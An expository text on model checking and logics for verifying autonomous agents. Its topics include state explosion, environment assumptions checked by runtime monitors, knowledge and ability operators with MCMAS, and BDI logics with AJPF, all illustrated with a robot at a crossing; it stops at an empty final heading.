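### Too many states

Combining independent parts of a system multiplies their numbers of states. Twenty robots with three states each have 3²⁰ combined states, or about 3.5 billion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking.

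The usual remedy is abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the requirement. If the robot measures a person's distance in centimetres up to ten metres, the designer might replace the 1,001 possible values with "near" and "far". As long as every step of the detailed model has a counterpart in the abstract one, any LTL formula about the retained details that holds in the abstract model also holds in the detailed one.

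However, a counterexample in the abstract model may not carry over to the detailed one. In the abstract model, someone might go from "far" to the middle of the crossing in one step, because "far" includes people standing just beyond the boundary between the two. The designer has to check whether the detailed model allows the whole trace. If it doesn't, adding a "middle" distance may remove the false alarm.

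The model checker can confirm that Wayne's controller, without interference from the world, keeps x in the range once x is there, but only for the starting values it tries. A short proof covers every integer without listing states. If x is 2, 3 or 4, the controller's next step makes it 3, 2 or 3 respectively, so x stays in the range. If x is outside the range, each step brings it one closer, so x eventually enters the range.

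The difficulty is finding a condition that every step preserves. Suppose x starts at 3 and the requirement is that it never equals 5. The condition x ≠ 5 is not preserved, because the controller would go from 6 to 5. But 2 ≤ x ≤ 4 is preserved, and it implies x ≠ 5. Finding such a stronger condition can take much thought in a large design. If the proof fails, either the design may be wrong or the condition may be too weak. A counterexample from a model checker is usually more helpful than a failed proof.

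### How much the environment model should allow

The simplest environment model lets every input take any value at every step, so an LTL formula that is true in it is true in every real environment with the same inputs. But the model can be very large, since n yes-or-no inputs give 2ⁿ combinations at every step. It can also make a reasonable requirement fail because of behavior that never happens in the real environment. For example, GF m fails for the crossing robot because the model lets the sensor report someone forever.

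A more detailed environment model excludes situations that the designer considers impossible. This makes the search smaller, and more requirements pass, but the results apply only if those situations never happen.

The unrestricted model is also not enough for branching-time formulas about what is possible, such as AG EF m (the robot can always move later). The formula is true in the three-state model because the sensor can clear at the next step from any state, and the model checker counts this choice by the environment as a possibility open to the robot. But a real sensor might be stuck on positive, and then the robot could never move.

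Module checking deals with this by separating the environment's choices from the system's and checking whether the formula remains true however the environment restricts its own choices, as long as it always has at least one left. AG EF m fails this test because the environment can choose never to clear the sensor. Module checking applies to an agent that the designer has already built, whereas realizability concerns whether any suitable agent exists. For LTL, module checking gives the same answer as ordinary model checking, because removing traces cannot make an LTL formula false.

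### Checking decisions separately from the world

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, combine an unrestricted environment with proof. They model-check only the component that makes the decisions, an approach the previous section introduced. That component usually reacts to simple signals, such as whether a reading has crossed a threshold, so it has few enough states to search. For the crossing robot, the method works like this:

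1. Describe the decision-making agent and its interface. It reads s and sets m.
2. Model-check the agent with s completely unrestricted. This proves G (s → ¬m).
3. Add facts about everything else, established by other means. If tests of the sensor support G (p → s), then G ¬(p ∧ m) follows by logic.
4. If the agent changes, start again from step 1. If only the facts about the world change, redo step 3.

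The model check in step 2 doesn't depend on how good the sensor is, so if the designer replaces the sensor, the result still holds and only the short argument in step 3 has to be rechecked. The designer could prove the same requirement by putting G (p → s) directly into the model, but would then have to rerun the model checker if the assumption changed.

Fisher and colleagues usually state the agent's requirements in terms of what it believes. They proved, for example, that if a robot searching for earthquake survivors believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, because a survivor could be under rubble where the sensors can't detect them. If the designer can also show that the sensors and motors work correctly, it follows that either the robot will find a survivor or the area really is empty.

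In another example, a satellite has to stay on a particular path. No one can prove that it always will, since a broken fuel line might push it off. The requirement is therefore divided in two. An analysis of the sensors has to show that the satellite will detect when it has left the path, and a model check has to show that its agent will then try to return. Attempts at such checks exposed a bug. If the satellite received an order to move elsewhere while recovering, it could end up trying to reach two places at once.

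They argue that the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This separates bad decisions from bad information, but the requirement would be vacuously true, like Wayne's, for an agent that never believes anything is unsafe. The designer should also check that the agent comes to believe there is danger when its sensors report it. Whether the sensors report real dangers is a separate question, which their paper leaves to other kinds of analysis.

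### Checking the environment model while the system runs

Designers sometimes need to make assumptions about the environment because an unrestricted one is too large or makes the requirement false. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to check those assumptions later. The designer writes them once in a simple language, and software turns them into an environment model for the model checker and a monitor that checks the finished system. If the monitor detects something the model ruled out, it reports that the proof no longer applies.

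They first tried this on a car's cruise control, which receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. They assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated at some point. These assumptions reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947, and the time fell by a similar proportion. For a simulated Mars rover with more inputs, the search ran out of memory without assumptions but finished after 10,438 states with them.

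The cruise control also shows how an assumption can hide a danger. The original program could override the driver and brake when conditions were unsafe. Ferrando and colleagues removed this ability, since a car arguably shouldn't overrule its driver. The requirement was roughly that the car keeps returning to a state in which it believes it is safe or is braking. This was now false in the unrestricted environment, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. The requirement held under the assumption that drivers never do this. In the simulator, however, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver accelerated.

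The other assumption also looks wrong. The cruise control can accelerate by itself, and its goal is to reach the speed limit, so the car may well get there without the driver touching the accelerator. The model checker never examined that case. The monitor would report it the first time it happened, so it makes sense to run the monitor during testing, before anyone relies on the proof.

Monitoring took very little time, averaging about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and neither figure grew as the runs got longer. But the monitor may report a failure late. In the rover test, the researchers made the mast fail to open, although the model assumed that it always opens on command. The monitor raised the alarm only when the rover gave its next command, to turn its wheels. If the rover had waited for the mast instead, the monitor would probably have raised no alarm.

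A monitor is also limited to what it can observe. The crossing robot has access to s and m, so its monitor can check G (m → X s), the assumption that the robot's own body trips its sensor. It cannot check G (p → s) from the same data, because s can be false either when the crossing is empty or when the sensor misses someone. Checking that assumption requires an independent source of information about p, such as a second sensor or a person reviewing video. No monitor can detect a violation of a liveness assumption such as GF ¬s unless the designer adds a deadline, for instance one clear reading in every thousand steps.

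## Adding knowledge and ability

The monitor in the previous section could not check G (p → s), because the robot receives the same data whether the crossing is empty or its sensor has missed someone. An LTL or CTL formula can describe either situation, but not the fact that the robot cannot tell them apart. These logics also have no operator for what the robot can achieve whatever its environment does. AG EF m can be true even if the robot can reach m only when the environment behaves in a particular way. Logicians have added one operator for knowledge and one for ability. Both are defined in terms of the model's states and traces, so they apply to any agent, however simple.

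### Knowledge as what an agent can rule out

The usual model for knowledge is the interpreted system, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised in the 1990s. At every step, each agent and the environment have their own local states, which together make up the global state. According to *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, an agent's local state contains all the information it can access. *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures* (2023) gives the standard definition of the operator K. The formula K φ, "the agent knows φ", is true at a step of a trace if φ is true at every step of every trace in the model where the agent has the same local state.

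Take the crossing robot with the rule m = ¬s, and let its local state be the values of s and m. Under G (p → s), the reachable states are {m}, {s} and {p, s}. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe a model checker of that name, which would find where K ¬p is true as follows:

1. Find the reachable states in which ¬p is false. The only one is {p, s}.
2. Add every reachable state that gives the robot the same local state as one of these. This adds {s}.
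3. K ¬p is true in the reachable states that remain. Only {m} remains.

So the robot knows that the crossing is clear exactly when its sensor reads clear. In {s} the crossing is also clear, but the robot cannot rule out {p, s}, so it knows neither p nor ¬p.

If the sensor can miss people, {p, m} is also reachable. The first step now finds {p, s} and {p, m}, the second adds {s} and {m}, and no states remain. The robot therefore never knows that the crossing is clear, even if the sensor misses only one person in a million, because a single reachable exception makes K ¬p false.

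Whatever an agent knows in this sense is true, because the actual situation is one of those in which the agent has its current local state. The stored information in Engelfriet and colleagues' logic can be wrong. K also covers everything that follows from the local state and the whole model, whether or not the agent's software works it out. Suppose the first robot has a clock, and a second robot's rule keeps it out of the crossing at even steps. Then the first robot knows at every even step that the second is not in the crossing. If someone changes the second robot's rule, the first may lose this knowledge even though it hasn't changed itself.

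### Acting on knowledge

A cautious designer might require the robot to move only if it knows the crossing is clear, G (m → K ¬p). If the sensor reports everyone, the robot can satisfy this by moving exactly when the sensor reports no one (m = ¬s). But if the sensor can miss people, the robot never knows the crossing is clear, so it can satisfy the requirement only by never moving. To let it move, the designer has to justify a stronger assumption about the sensor, add a second sensor, or require only a high probability that the crossing is clear. MCK, another model checker for knowledge, has some support for probabilities.

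A knowledge-based program consists of rules of the form "if the agent knows φ, do a". An agent can't run such a program directly. Someone has to replace each test of knowledge with a test of the agent's local state. For example, K ¬p (the agent knows that p is false) might become ¬s, where s is a local variable. Choosing these tests is circular, because what the agent knows depends on which states are reachable, which depends on what the program does. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) therefore considers only agents that can tell the time and conditions that contain no temporal operators. Each program then has exactly one implementation.

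### Agents with and without memory

What an agent knows also depends on what it remembers. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* describes an agent with perfect recall as one whose local state encodes everything that has happened so far from its point of view. In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013), the local state is the whole sequence of observations since step 0. A simpler local state contains only the agent's current observation and whatever the designer has chosen to store.

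The difference matters for the early-warning sensor, which reports anyone who will be in the crossing at the next step. A robot whose local state is just the current reading never knows that the crossing is clear, because the reading is about the next step. A robot with perfect recall knows that the crossing is clear exactly when the previous reading was clear. After a positive reading, the crossing may still be clear because the reading may be a false alarm, but the robot can't know that it is. The rule that worked for this sensor earlier, moving exactly when the previous reading was clear, therefore amounts to moving exactly when a robot with perfect recall would know that the crossing is clear.

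With perfect recall, the robot has to distinguish every possible history of readings. The number of histories doubles with each reading and reaches 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, after 35 readings. Here the robot only needs to store one bit, the previous reading. Lomuscio and colleagues point out that a designer can encode limited memory like this in an ordinary local state, but has to work out in advance what the agent needs to remember.

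### Knowing what others know

Formulas with K can be nested, which is useful when several agents have to coordinate. In an example from Lomuscio and colleagues, a sender transmits one bit over a channel that may drop messages. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, and then keeps sending acknowledgements.

Suppose the bit is 0 and the sender has received an acknowledgement. The receiver acknowledges only after receiving the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit is 0. Checking this with MCMAS confirms it, but also shows that the bit is not common knowledge. Common knowledge requires that both agents know the bit, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This requirement fails because, in every row of the table except the last, one agent has the same local state as in the next row.

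| Sender | Receiver | Who cannot rule out the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0, acknowledged | Has received 0 | Receiver |
| Bit is 0, not acknowledged | Has received 0 | Sender |
| Bit is 0, not acknowledged | Has received nothing | Receiver |
| Bit is 1, not acknowledged | Has received nothing | – |

The receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived. If the acknowledgement was lost, the sender can't tell whether the bit arrived, and if the bit was lost, the receiver can't tell its value. Sending more acknowledgements doesn't help, because the receiver never finds out whether any of them arrived. Two robots that communicate over such a channel therefore shouldn't have a rule that requires common knowledge before either enters a crossing.

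A specification can require that an agent not know something. In the dining cryptographers protocol, a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner, without revealing who. Each member tosses a coin and shows it to the neighbour on the right. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that a member who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a member paid. A member who didn't pay may learn that someone else did, but must never know who. Lomuscio and colleagues report that MCMAS verified this for 60 cryptographers in 14 seconds, while MCK took about 13 hours for 20 on the same computer.

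### What the robot can ensure

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced the operator for ability. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ φ means that the robot has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Their model, a concurrent game structure, consists of:

- a set of players, such as the robot and the world;
- a set of states, with the propositions that are true in each;
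- the moves available to each player in each state;
- a function that gives the next state for every combination of moves.

All the players choose their moves at the same time, and a strategy can depend on the whole sequence of states so far. Once the robot's strategy is fixed, the other players' choices can still produce many traces. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ φ is true if the robot has a strategy that makes φ true of all of them. The brackets can also contain a group of players who work together. The operator is the same as CTL's E when the brackets contain every player, and the same as A when they are empty.

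Alur and colleagues give the example of a train that must ask a controller for permission to pass a gate. The controller can grant, refuse or delay a request, and the train can turn back even after a grant. From their description, one can work out what each side can ensure while the train is outside:

| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ F inside | No | The controller can refuse every request |
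| ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ F inside | No | The train can stay outside |
| ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ F inside | Yes | The train asks, the controller agrees and the train enters |
| ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G ¬inside | Yes | The controller never grants a request |

The CTL formula EF inside expresses only the cooperative possibility in the third row. A specification for a real computer, the Gigamax, had the same weakness. To check that every processor could always eventually read and write a memory cell, engineers used a CTL formula of the form AG (EF read ∧ EF write). That formula is true even if a processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. If each EF is replaced with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F, the formula requires that processor a can get access by itself.

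At the crossing, suppose the robot sets m and the world sets p at the same time, and the robot starts off still. Then ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬(p ∧ m) is true, because the robot can stand still forever. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ GF m is also true, because it can move at every step. But

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (G ¬(p ∧ m) ∧ GF m)

is false. Whenever the robot moves, the world may put a person in the crossing at that same step. An agent that can ensure each of two things may be unable to ensure both, so the designer has to put requirements that must hold together inside the same operator. The combined formula belongs to ATL*, which allows any LTL formula after the brackets. The simpler logic ATL allows only one temporal operator after each pair of brackets.

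When moves are simultaneous, sometimes neither side can ensure its goal. The robot can't ensure X (m ↔ ¬p), that it will be moving at the next step exactly if the crossing is empty, and the world can't ensure the opposite, because each would have to guess the other's next move. Earlier, when one side always moved first, the environment had a winning strategy whenever the agent didn't. Alur and colleagues can also model a player that reacts within the same step, by treating each possible reaction as a move. A robot that reacts to s would have four moves: stay, go, copy the report (m = s) and do the opposite (m = ¬s). If the sensor reports everyone, the robot can avoid hitting anyone by always choosing the fourth.

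The operator expresses what an agent can do, not what it will do. Mansky and Gunter's *Using Locales to Define a Rely-Guarantee Temporal Logic* illustrates this with two agents, A and B, who each have a switch for the same light. The light changes whenever exactly one of them presses. Neither agent alone can ensure that the light eventually stays on, because the other can always interfere. If B does stop pressing at some point, A can succeed by pressing whenever the light is off, but it isn't enough for A to know that B can stop. Mansky and Gunter therefore define a logic in which a formula can rely on what the other agent's strategy does guarantee. Their printed transition function omits the light's previous state, so under that function, if the light were off when B stopped, A would press forever and the light would never come on.

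### Naming the strategies

A designer might want a single rule that keeps the robot from ever hitting anyone, whatever the world does, and also keeps it moving if the world cooperates. The two ATL* formulas ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬(p ∧ m) and ⟨⟨robot, world⟩⟩ GF m don't require this, because a different rule can satisfy each one, such as staying parked for the first and moving recklessly for the second. Alur and colleagues discuss a more general logic in which one first chooses a strategy and then makes several separate statements about its outcomes.

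Strategy logic takes this further by giving strategies names:

∃x (∀y (robot, x)(world, y) G ¬(p ∧ m) ∧ ∃y (robot, x)(world, y) GF m)

Here (robot, x) means that the robot follows strategy x. The same x appears in both halves, so one strategy has to satisfy both. If the sensor reports every person and the robot can react within the step, m = ¬s is such a strategy.

Names also let us give several agents the same strategy, as in a fleet of robots with identical software. Suppose two robots face each other across a crossing with room for only one. In ATL they can ensure that one gets across, because one can go while the other waits. But if both must follow the same strategy x, and x depends only on the states so far, they always choose the same move, so either both wait or both go. The designer has to give them something that differs, such as a serial number.

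### Strategies that the agent can follow

So far, a strategy could depend on the whole state, including p, which permits the unusable rule m = ¬p from earlier. Alur and colleagues therefore define a version in which each player observes only some of the propositions and its strategy can depend only on those. They exclude formulas whose goal involves something the player can't observe, because the player couldn't tell whether it had reached the goal. That seems too strict for safety requirements, since it would exclude ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬(p ∧ m), which a robot that stays parked satisfies.

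The more common approach allows any goal but requires a uniform strategy, in which the agent makes the same move whenever it has the same local state. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes how to check this for agents that decide from their current local state alone. The algorithm guesses a uniform strategy, deletes every step the strategy does not allow, and checks whether the goal holds on all remaining paths. A robot that sees only s has 2² = 4 such strategies, since it can move or stay for each of two readings. If the sensor can miss people, only the strategy of never moving is safe.

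Even when a uniform strategy would work, the agent may not know which one to use. Suppose the robot comes to a fork where one of the two lanes leads into a hole that its sensor can't detect, and it can't turn back. "Always go left" and "always go right" are both uniform strategies. Wherever the hole is, one of them gets the robot across. The robot knows this, since K ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F across is true, but it doesn't know which of the two will work.

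Researchers handle this with two definitions of ability. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses both. Under the objective definition, a strategy has to succeed only from the actual state, so the robot counts as able to get across. Under the subjective definition, the strategy has to succeed from every state that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, so the robot counts as unable to. The objective definition may be enough if an engineer who knows where the hole is programs the robot. If the robot has to choose its own strategy, the designer needs the subjective definition.

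### Writing the model for MCMAS

In MCMAS, the designer describes each agent by its variables, its actions, a protocol that lists the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for how the variables change. A special agent represents the environment. For the crossing robot, the environment would contain p and s, and the robot's description would list s, but not p, as observable. The protocol would allow only "move" when s is false and only "wait" when s is true. The designer then adds the initial states, any fairness conditions and the formulas to check.

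All agents choose their actions based on their current local states, and the actions take effect at the same time. The robot's choice at one step therefore sets m at the next, so the robot needs the early-warning sensor. If its local state includes m, m also records whether the previous reading was clear, so the robot satisfies G (m → K ¬p) without extra memory.

MCMAS can often return a strategy as well as confirm that one exists. Lomuscio and colleagues use the example of Tian Ji, a general who races three horses against a king's. The king's horse is faster in each class, but the general knows the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. In the strategy MCMAS finds, the general loses the first race with his slowest horse, then wins with his fastest against the king's second-fastest and with his second-fastest against the king's slowest.

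The designer has to choose the right setting, though. By default, MCMAS lets an agent take different actions in states it can't tell apart, which Lomuscio and colleagues describe as a kind of guessing. If the designer lists both positions of the hole as initial states, MCMAS would by default report that the robot can get across. With the option for uniform strategies, it would report that the robot can't, because no single strategy works from both initial states.

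### Checking what a submarine knows

In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues (2011) applied MCMAS to Autosub6000, a research submarine that works under ice, out of contact with its ship. They translated an engineering model of about 15,000 lines into 27 agents, including the environment and a human observer on the ship. Software then added 13 possible faults, such as low battery power or a failure to get around an obstacle. They wrote 85 requirements with the engineers, and MCMAS checked all of them in just under two hours, using about 203 MB of memory. The model had about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states, out of 6.2 × 10²⁷ conceivable ones.

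Some requirements were about what the submarine's parts know. One dealt with a state in which mission control ends the mission early:

AG (`ended` → (K (f₁ ∨ … ∨ f₅) ∧ ¬K f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬K f₅))

Here K is the knowledge of mission control, f₁ is low power, and f₂ to f₅ are four kinds of failure in avoiding obstacles. The formula was true, so mission control always knows that at least one of the five has happened but never which. Ezekiel and colleagues count this as a successful diagnosis. It is enough to decide to end the mission, but would not be enough for a repair. The system also met the requirement that whenever the echosounder knows it has detected an obstacle, the part that plans the way around it eventually learns that there is something to avoid.

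These results describe knowledge in a model with 13 faults. If some other fault could also end the mission and leave mission control in the same local state, K (f₁ ∨ … ∨ f₅) would be false of the real submarine. Leaving such a fault out of the model therefore makes the agent appear to know more than it does. Verification exposed mistakes in the model, which the researchers corrected before reporting the results.

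### Newer logics and tools

Critics of MCMAS focus on how it represents communication. Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021), in *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that interpreted systems and concurrent game structures imitate messages by letting agents see each other's variables, and that this is unrealistic for many distributed systems. *R-CHECK* (2022) presents a tool in which agents send actual messages and can change whom they communicate with while running, whereas MCMAS fixes the communication structure. The group behind MCMAS offers experimental versions for *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, including one for systems with any number of agents.

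*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies interpreted systems to protocols that let several processes agree on a decision. *ATL*AS* (2025) is a tool that checks ATL* formulas on both finite and infinite traces. *I Would If I Could* adds updates that change which actions are available, so a formula can describe what a robot could do if it gained or lost an action.

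*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds long-run averages to ATL*. The formula GF m requires the robot to move infinitely often but puts no limit on how rarely it moves. In the extended logic, a designer can require a single strategy under which the robot never hits anyone and moves in at least one step out of ten on average. The memory such a strategy needs can grow in proportion to the denominator of the required average, so a target of 1/1,000 may take about a hundred times as much memory as a target of 1/10.

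## Adding beliefs, goals and intentions

The crossing robot never knows that the crossing is clear if its sensor can miss people. It can still believe this, since beliefs can be false. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics describe agents by their reasons for acting, namely what they believe, want and have decided to do.

These logics build on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, which Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarise in *BDI Logics*. Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it involves commitment. For example, someone who intends to drive to a lecture tomorrow stops looking at train timetables. Commitment saves effort, since no agent has time to work out the best plan again at every moment. An agent drops an intention only when it has achieved it, comes to believe it is impossible, or gives up a larger intention that it served.

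### Possible worlds with branching futures

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, added the operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND to a logic similar to CTL*. They use goals instead of desires because desires can conflict, and Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent. In their models, each possible world is a tree whose branches are the courses of events still open. An agent that is unsure which world it is in considers several of these trees possible.

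At each moment, the agent has a set of belief worlds, a set of goal worlds and a set of intention worlds. BEL φ is true if φ is true at that moment in every belief world, and GOAL φ and INTEND φ work the same way with the other two sets. Knowledge is defined similarly, except that the situations an agent cannot rule out always include the actual one. A belief can be false because the belief worlds may not include the actual world.

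Suppose the robot's sensor reads clear and the robot has two belief worlds. The crossing is empty now in both worlds, but in one of them a person will arrive at the next step whatever the robot does. In each world, the robot can either move or wait.

| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BEL ¬p | Yes | The crossing is empty now in both worlds |
| BEL AX ¬p | No | In one world, someone is there at the next step |
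| BEL EX m | Yes | Both worlds have a branch on which the robot moves next |
| INTEND AX m | Only if the robot has decided to move | The intention worlds then keep only the branches on which it moves |

The branches also record whether each action succeeded or failed, because a failed attempt changes the world too. For example, a robot that stalls halfway across is in a different position from one that never set off.

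Rao and Georgeff require every belief world to have a goal world that is a copy of it with some branches removed, a condition they call strong realism. Every goal world must have an intention world related to it in the same way. The agent thus chooses its goals from the futures it believes are open, and its intentions from its goals.

The agent may also have goal worlds that are not copies of any belief world, so it can intend something without intending the side effects. For example, a patient may believe that fillings always hurt, and intend to have a tooth filled without intending to be in pain. Every belief world with a filling also contains pain. But if the patient has an extra goal world with a painless filling, and a copy of it among the intention worlds, then GOAL pain and INTEND pain are both false.

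### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque, working at about the same time, defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Their possible worlds are single timelines, and the worlds an agent prefers are a selection from its belief worlds. Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the definition, in three steps:

- The agent has the achievement goal φ if it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is false now: PREF F φ ∧ BEL ¬φ.
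- It has the persistent goal φ if it has the achievement goal φ and keeps it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be: AGOAL φ ∧ (AGOAL φ U (BEL φ ∨ BEL G ¬φ)).
- It intends φ if it has the persistent goal φ and believes that it will eventually do something that makes φ true.

Under this definition, what an agent intends now depends on what happens later. Suppose two robots are in the same internal state at step 0, both waiting for a pedestrian to leave. An operator cancels the first robot's errand at step 5, and the second robot gets across at step 8. At step 0, only the second had the persistent goal of getting across, because the first later gave it up while still believing that it could succeed. Cohen and Levesque also have a version in which other specified reasons can end the goal, but that version depends on the future too.

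Singh, Rao and Georgeff object in *Formal Methods in DAI* that this theory makes persistence sufficient for success. In the simplified definition, φ U ψ requires ψ to become true at some point, so a robot that has the persistent goal and never believes it to be out of reach must eventually believe that it has succeeded. A robot that pushes at a locked gate forever, without ever believing that it has succeeded or that the goal is out of reach, therefore doesn't have the persistent goal. A weaker "until" that also allows the goal to last forever would fix this case. Singh and colleagues prefer to leave commitment out of the definition and treat it as a rule about how an agent revises its intentions. They add that, to succeed, an agent must also know how to achieve what it intends and act on the intention.

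The definition deals only partly with side effects. Since the preferred worlds are all belief worlds, the dental patient prefers anything that happens in every belief world, including the pain. If the patient later hears about an anaesthetic, this preference disappears, so the pain was never a persistent goal. But if the patient still believes that fillings hurt right up until the tooth is filled, then under the definition the patient intends the pain.

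### How much an agent must believe

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, strong realism gives an axiom that links intention to belief. For any φ about a single state,

INTEND EF φ → BEL EF φ

so an agent can intend to make φ possible only if it believes that φ is possible. To see why, take any belief world. It has a pruned copy among the goal worlds, which has a pruned copy among the intention worlds. If every intention world has a branch that leads to φ, this last copy does. Pruning only removes branches, so the belief world has that branch as well.

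The axiom keeps an agent from intending something it believes it cannot achieve. This matters because agents base further plans on their intentions. For example, a robot that intended to cross while believing the far gate was locked might promise a delivery on the other side.

The main argument against the axiom is that an agent may reasonably intend something without being sure that it is possible. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the gate is locked for good. In one of its belief worlds no branch leads across, so the axiom prevents it from intending to get across, even though trying the gate would be sensible. Cohen and Levesque's definition is stricter still, since the agent must believe that it will succeed. A weaker axiom would require only that the agent not believe success to be impossible.

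| What the robot must believe to intend to get across | The gate may be locked | The gate is open, but people may block the way for ever |
|---|---|---|
| It will get across by its own action | Cannot intend | Cannot intend |
| Some possible future takes it across | Cannot intend | Can intend |
| No belief that crossing is impossible | Can intend | Can intend |

A defender of the axiom can reply that the robot should intend to try the gate, which it believes it can do. That works, but the specification then omits the robot's reason for trying the gate. The weakest condition seems sufficient for a robot that must act under uncertainty, since it still rules out hopeless intentions. It is also closer to the constraints that Singh and colleagues list, under which an agent's intentions must be consistent with its beliefs about what will happen, but the agent need not believe it will succeed.

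### From possible worlds to programs

To check BEL ¬p on a real robot, we have to know its belief worlds. For knowledge, the robot's local state and the model's reachable states determine which worlds it can't rule out. In a BDI logic, the designer chooses the three sets of worlds, and nothing in the robot's code or memory shows whether the choice is right. Rao and Georgeff (1998) acknowledge in *Decision procedures for BDI logics* that it had been unclear how formal theories of agents could help anyone build an agent. They attribute this to the weak semantics and missing axioms of most such theories, but better axioms alone would not connect the worlds to a program.

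When possible worlds are used to model belief, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, just as it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, an agent that believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them.

Wooldridge (1992), in *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, started from the computation instead. He defined agents that have beliefs, send messages and act. He then gave two execution models, one synchronous and one interleaved, which determine what counts as a run of the system. Each run can serve as a model for a temporal logic, so a formula about an agent's beliefs describes what the agent believes at some point in a run.

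Wooldridge later called a theory of agents computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete model of computation. Knowledge in interpreted systems is grounded in this sense because local states are states of a program. Belief is harder to ground because a local state shows what the agent can rule out but not which falsehoods it accepts, so someone has to decide which part of the state counts as the agent's beliefs.

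### Beliefs as stored entries

Some programming languages make that decision by storing beliefs in a list. One is GOAL, which has the same name as the operator. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduce it in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* to close the gap between agent logics and agent programs. A GOAL agent has a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, both sets of logical formulas. BEL φ is true if φ follows from Σ, and GOAL φ is true if φ is in Γ.

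An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and it can't have a goal that contradicts itself or that the agent already believes to be true. But separate goals may conflict. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema without having the impossible goal of being at both at once. When the agent believes it has achieved a goal, that goal disappears from Γ. The program thus carries out the agent's commitment without having to refer to the future.

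For the crossing robot, Σ might contain "the sensor reads clear" and "if the sensor reads clear, the way is clear", while Γ contains "across". Under one rule, the robot moves if it believes that the way is clear and has the goal "across". The belief that the way is clear isn't stored, but it follows from the two entries in Σ. An agent in this language is still a perfect reasoner in theory, but a computer can work out what follows from a finite list of simple formulas.

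Gwendolen, another BDI language, gives agents a library of plans. The robot's plans could look like this:

```
+!across : { B clear }  ← move;
+!across : { ~B clear } ← *clear;
```

Here `+!across` means the robot has taken on the goal of getting across. Each plan has a condition in braces, followed by an arrow and what the robot does if the condition holds. With the first plan it moves, and with the second it waits until it believes `clear`. It keeps choosing between them until it believes `across`. The condition `~B clear` means the robot doesn't believe the way is clear, so it also holds when the robot has no information.

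### Model checking an agent program

In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe AJPF, a model checker for such programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which explores every way a Java program can run. The interpreters for Gwendolen and several other agent languages, including GOAL, are Java programs, so AJPF can check an agent's actual code instead of a separately written model.

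AJPF's property language is LTL with five kinds of basic statement:

| Statement about agent a and fact f | True when |
|---|---|
| a believes f | f follows from a's beliefs, as the agent's language defines this |
| a has the goal f | f is among a's goals |
| a intends f | f is among a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
| a does f | The last action that changed the environment was f, by a |
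| f is a percept | f is true in the environment program |

Each f is a single fact, so a designer can't express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs or state the axiom INTEND EF φ → BEL EF φ. Intention is much simpler here than in Cohen and Levesque's definition. To intend something, an agent needs a goal and a plan for it, but doesn't have to persist or expect to succeed.

The environment has to be a Java program too. It can simulate the world, or it can supply percepts at random. AJPF then explores the agent and the environment together:

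1. It runs an agent through one reasoning cycle, in which the agent typically takes in its percepts, updates its beliefs and carries out part of a plan.
2. It checks the property.
3. Wherever the environment makes a random choice, such as whether the sensor reports someone, AJPF saves the state so that it can come back and try the other options.
4. If it reaches a state it has already seen, it goes back to the most recent choice with an option left to try.

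When percepts are random, this is the unrestricted-environment method from the section on checking. The number of percept combinations can grow quickly, so *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* limits them in its studies. For its satellites, percepts can change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. The search therefore misses runs in which percepts change while the agent is reasoning.

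### What belief adds at the crossing

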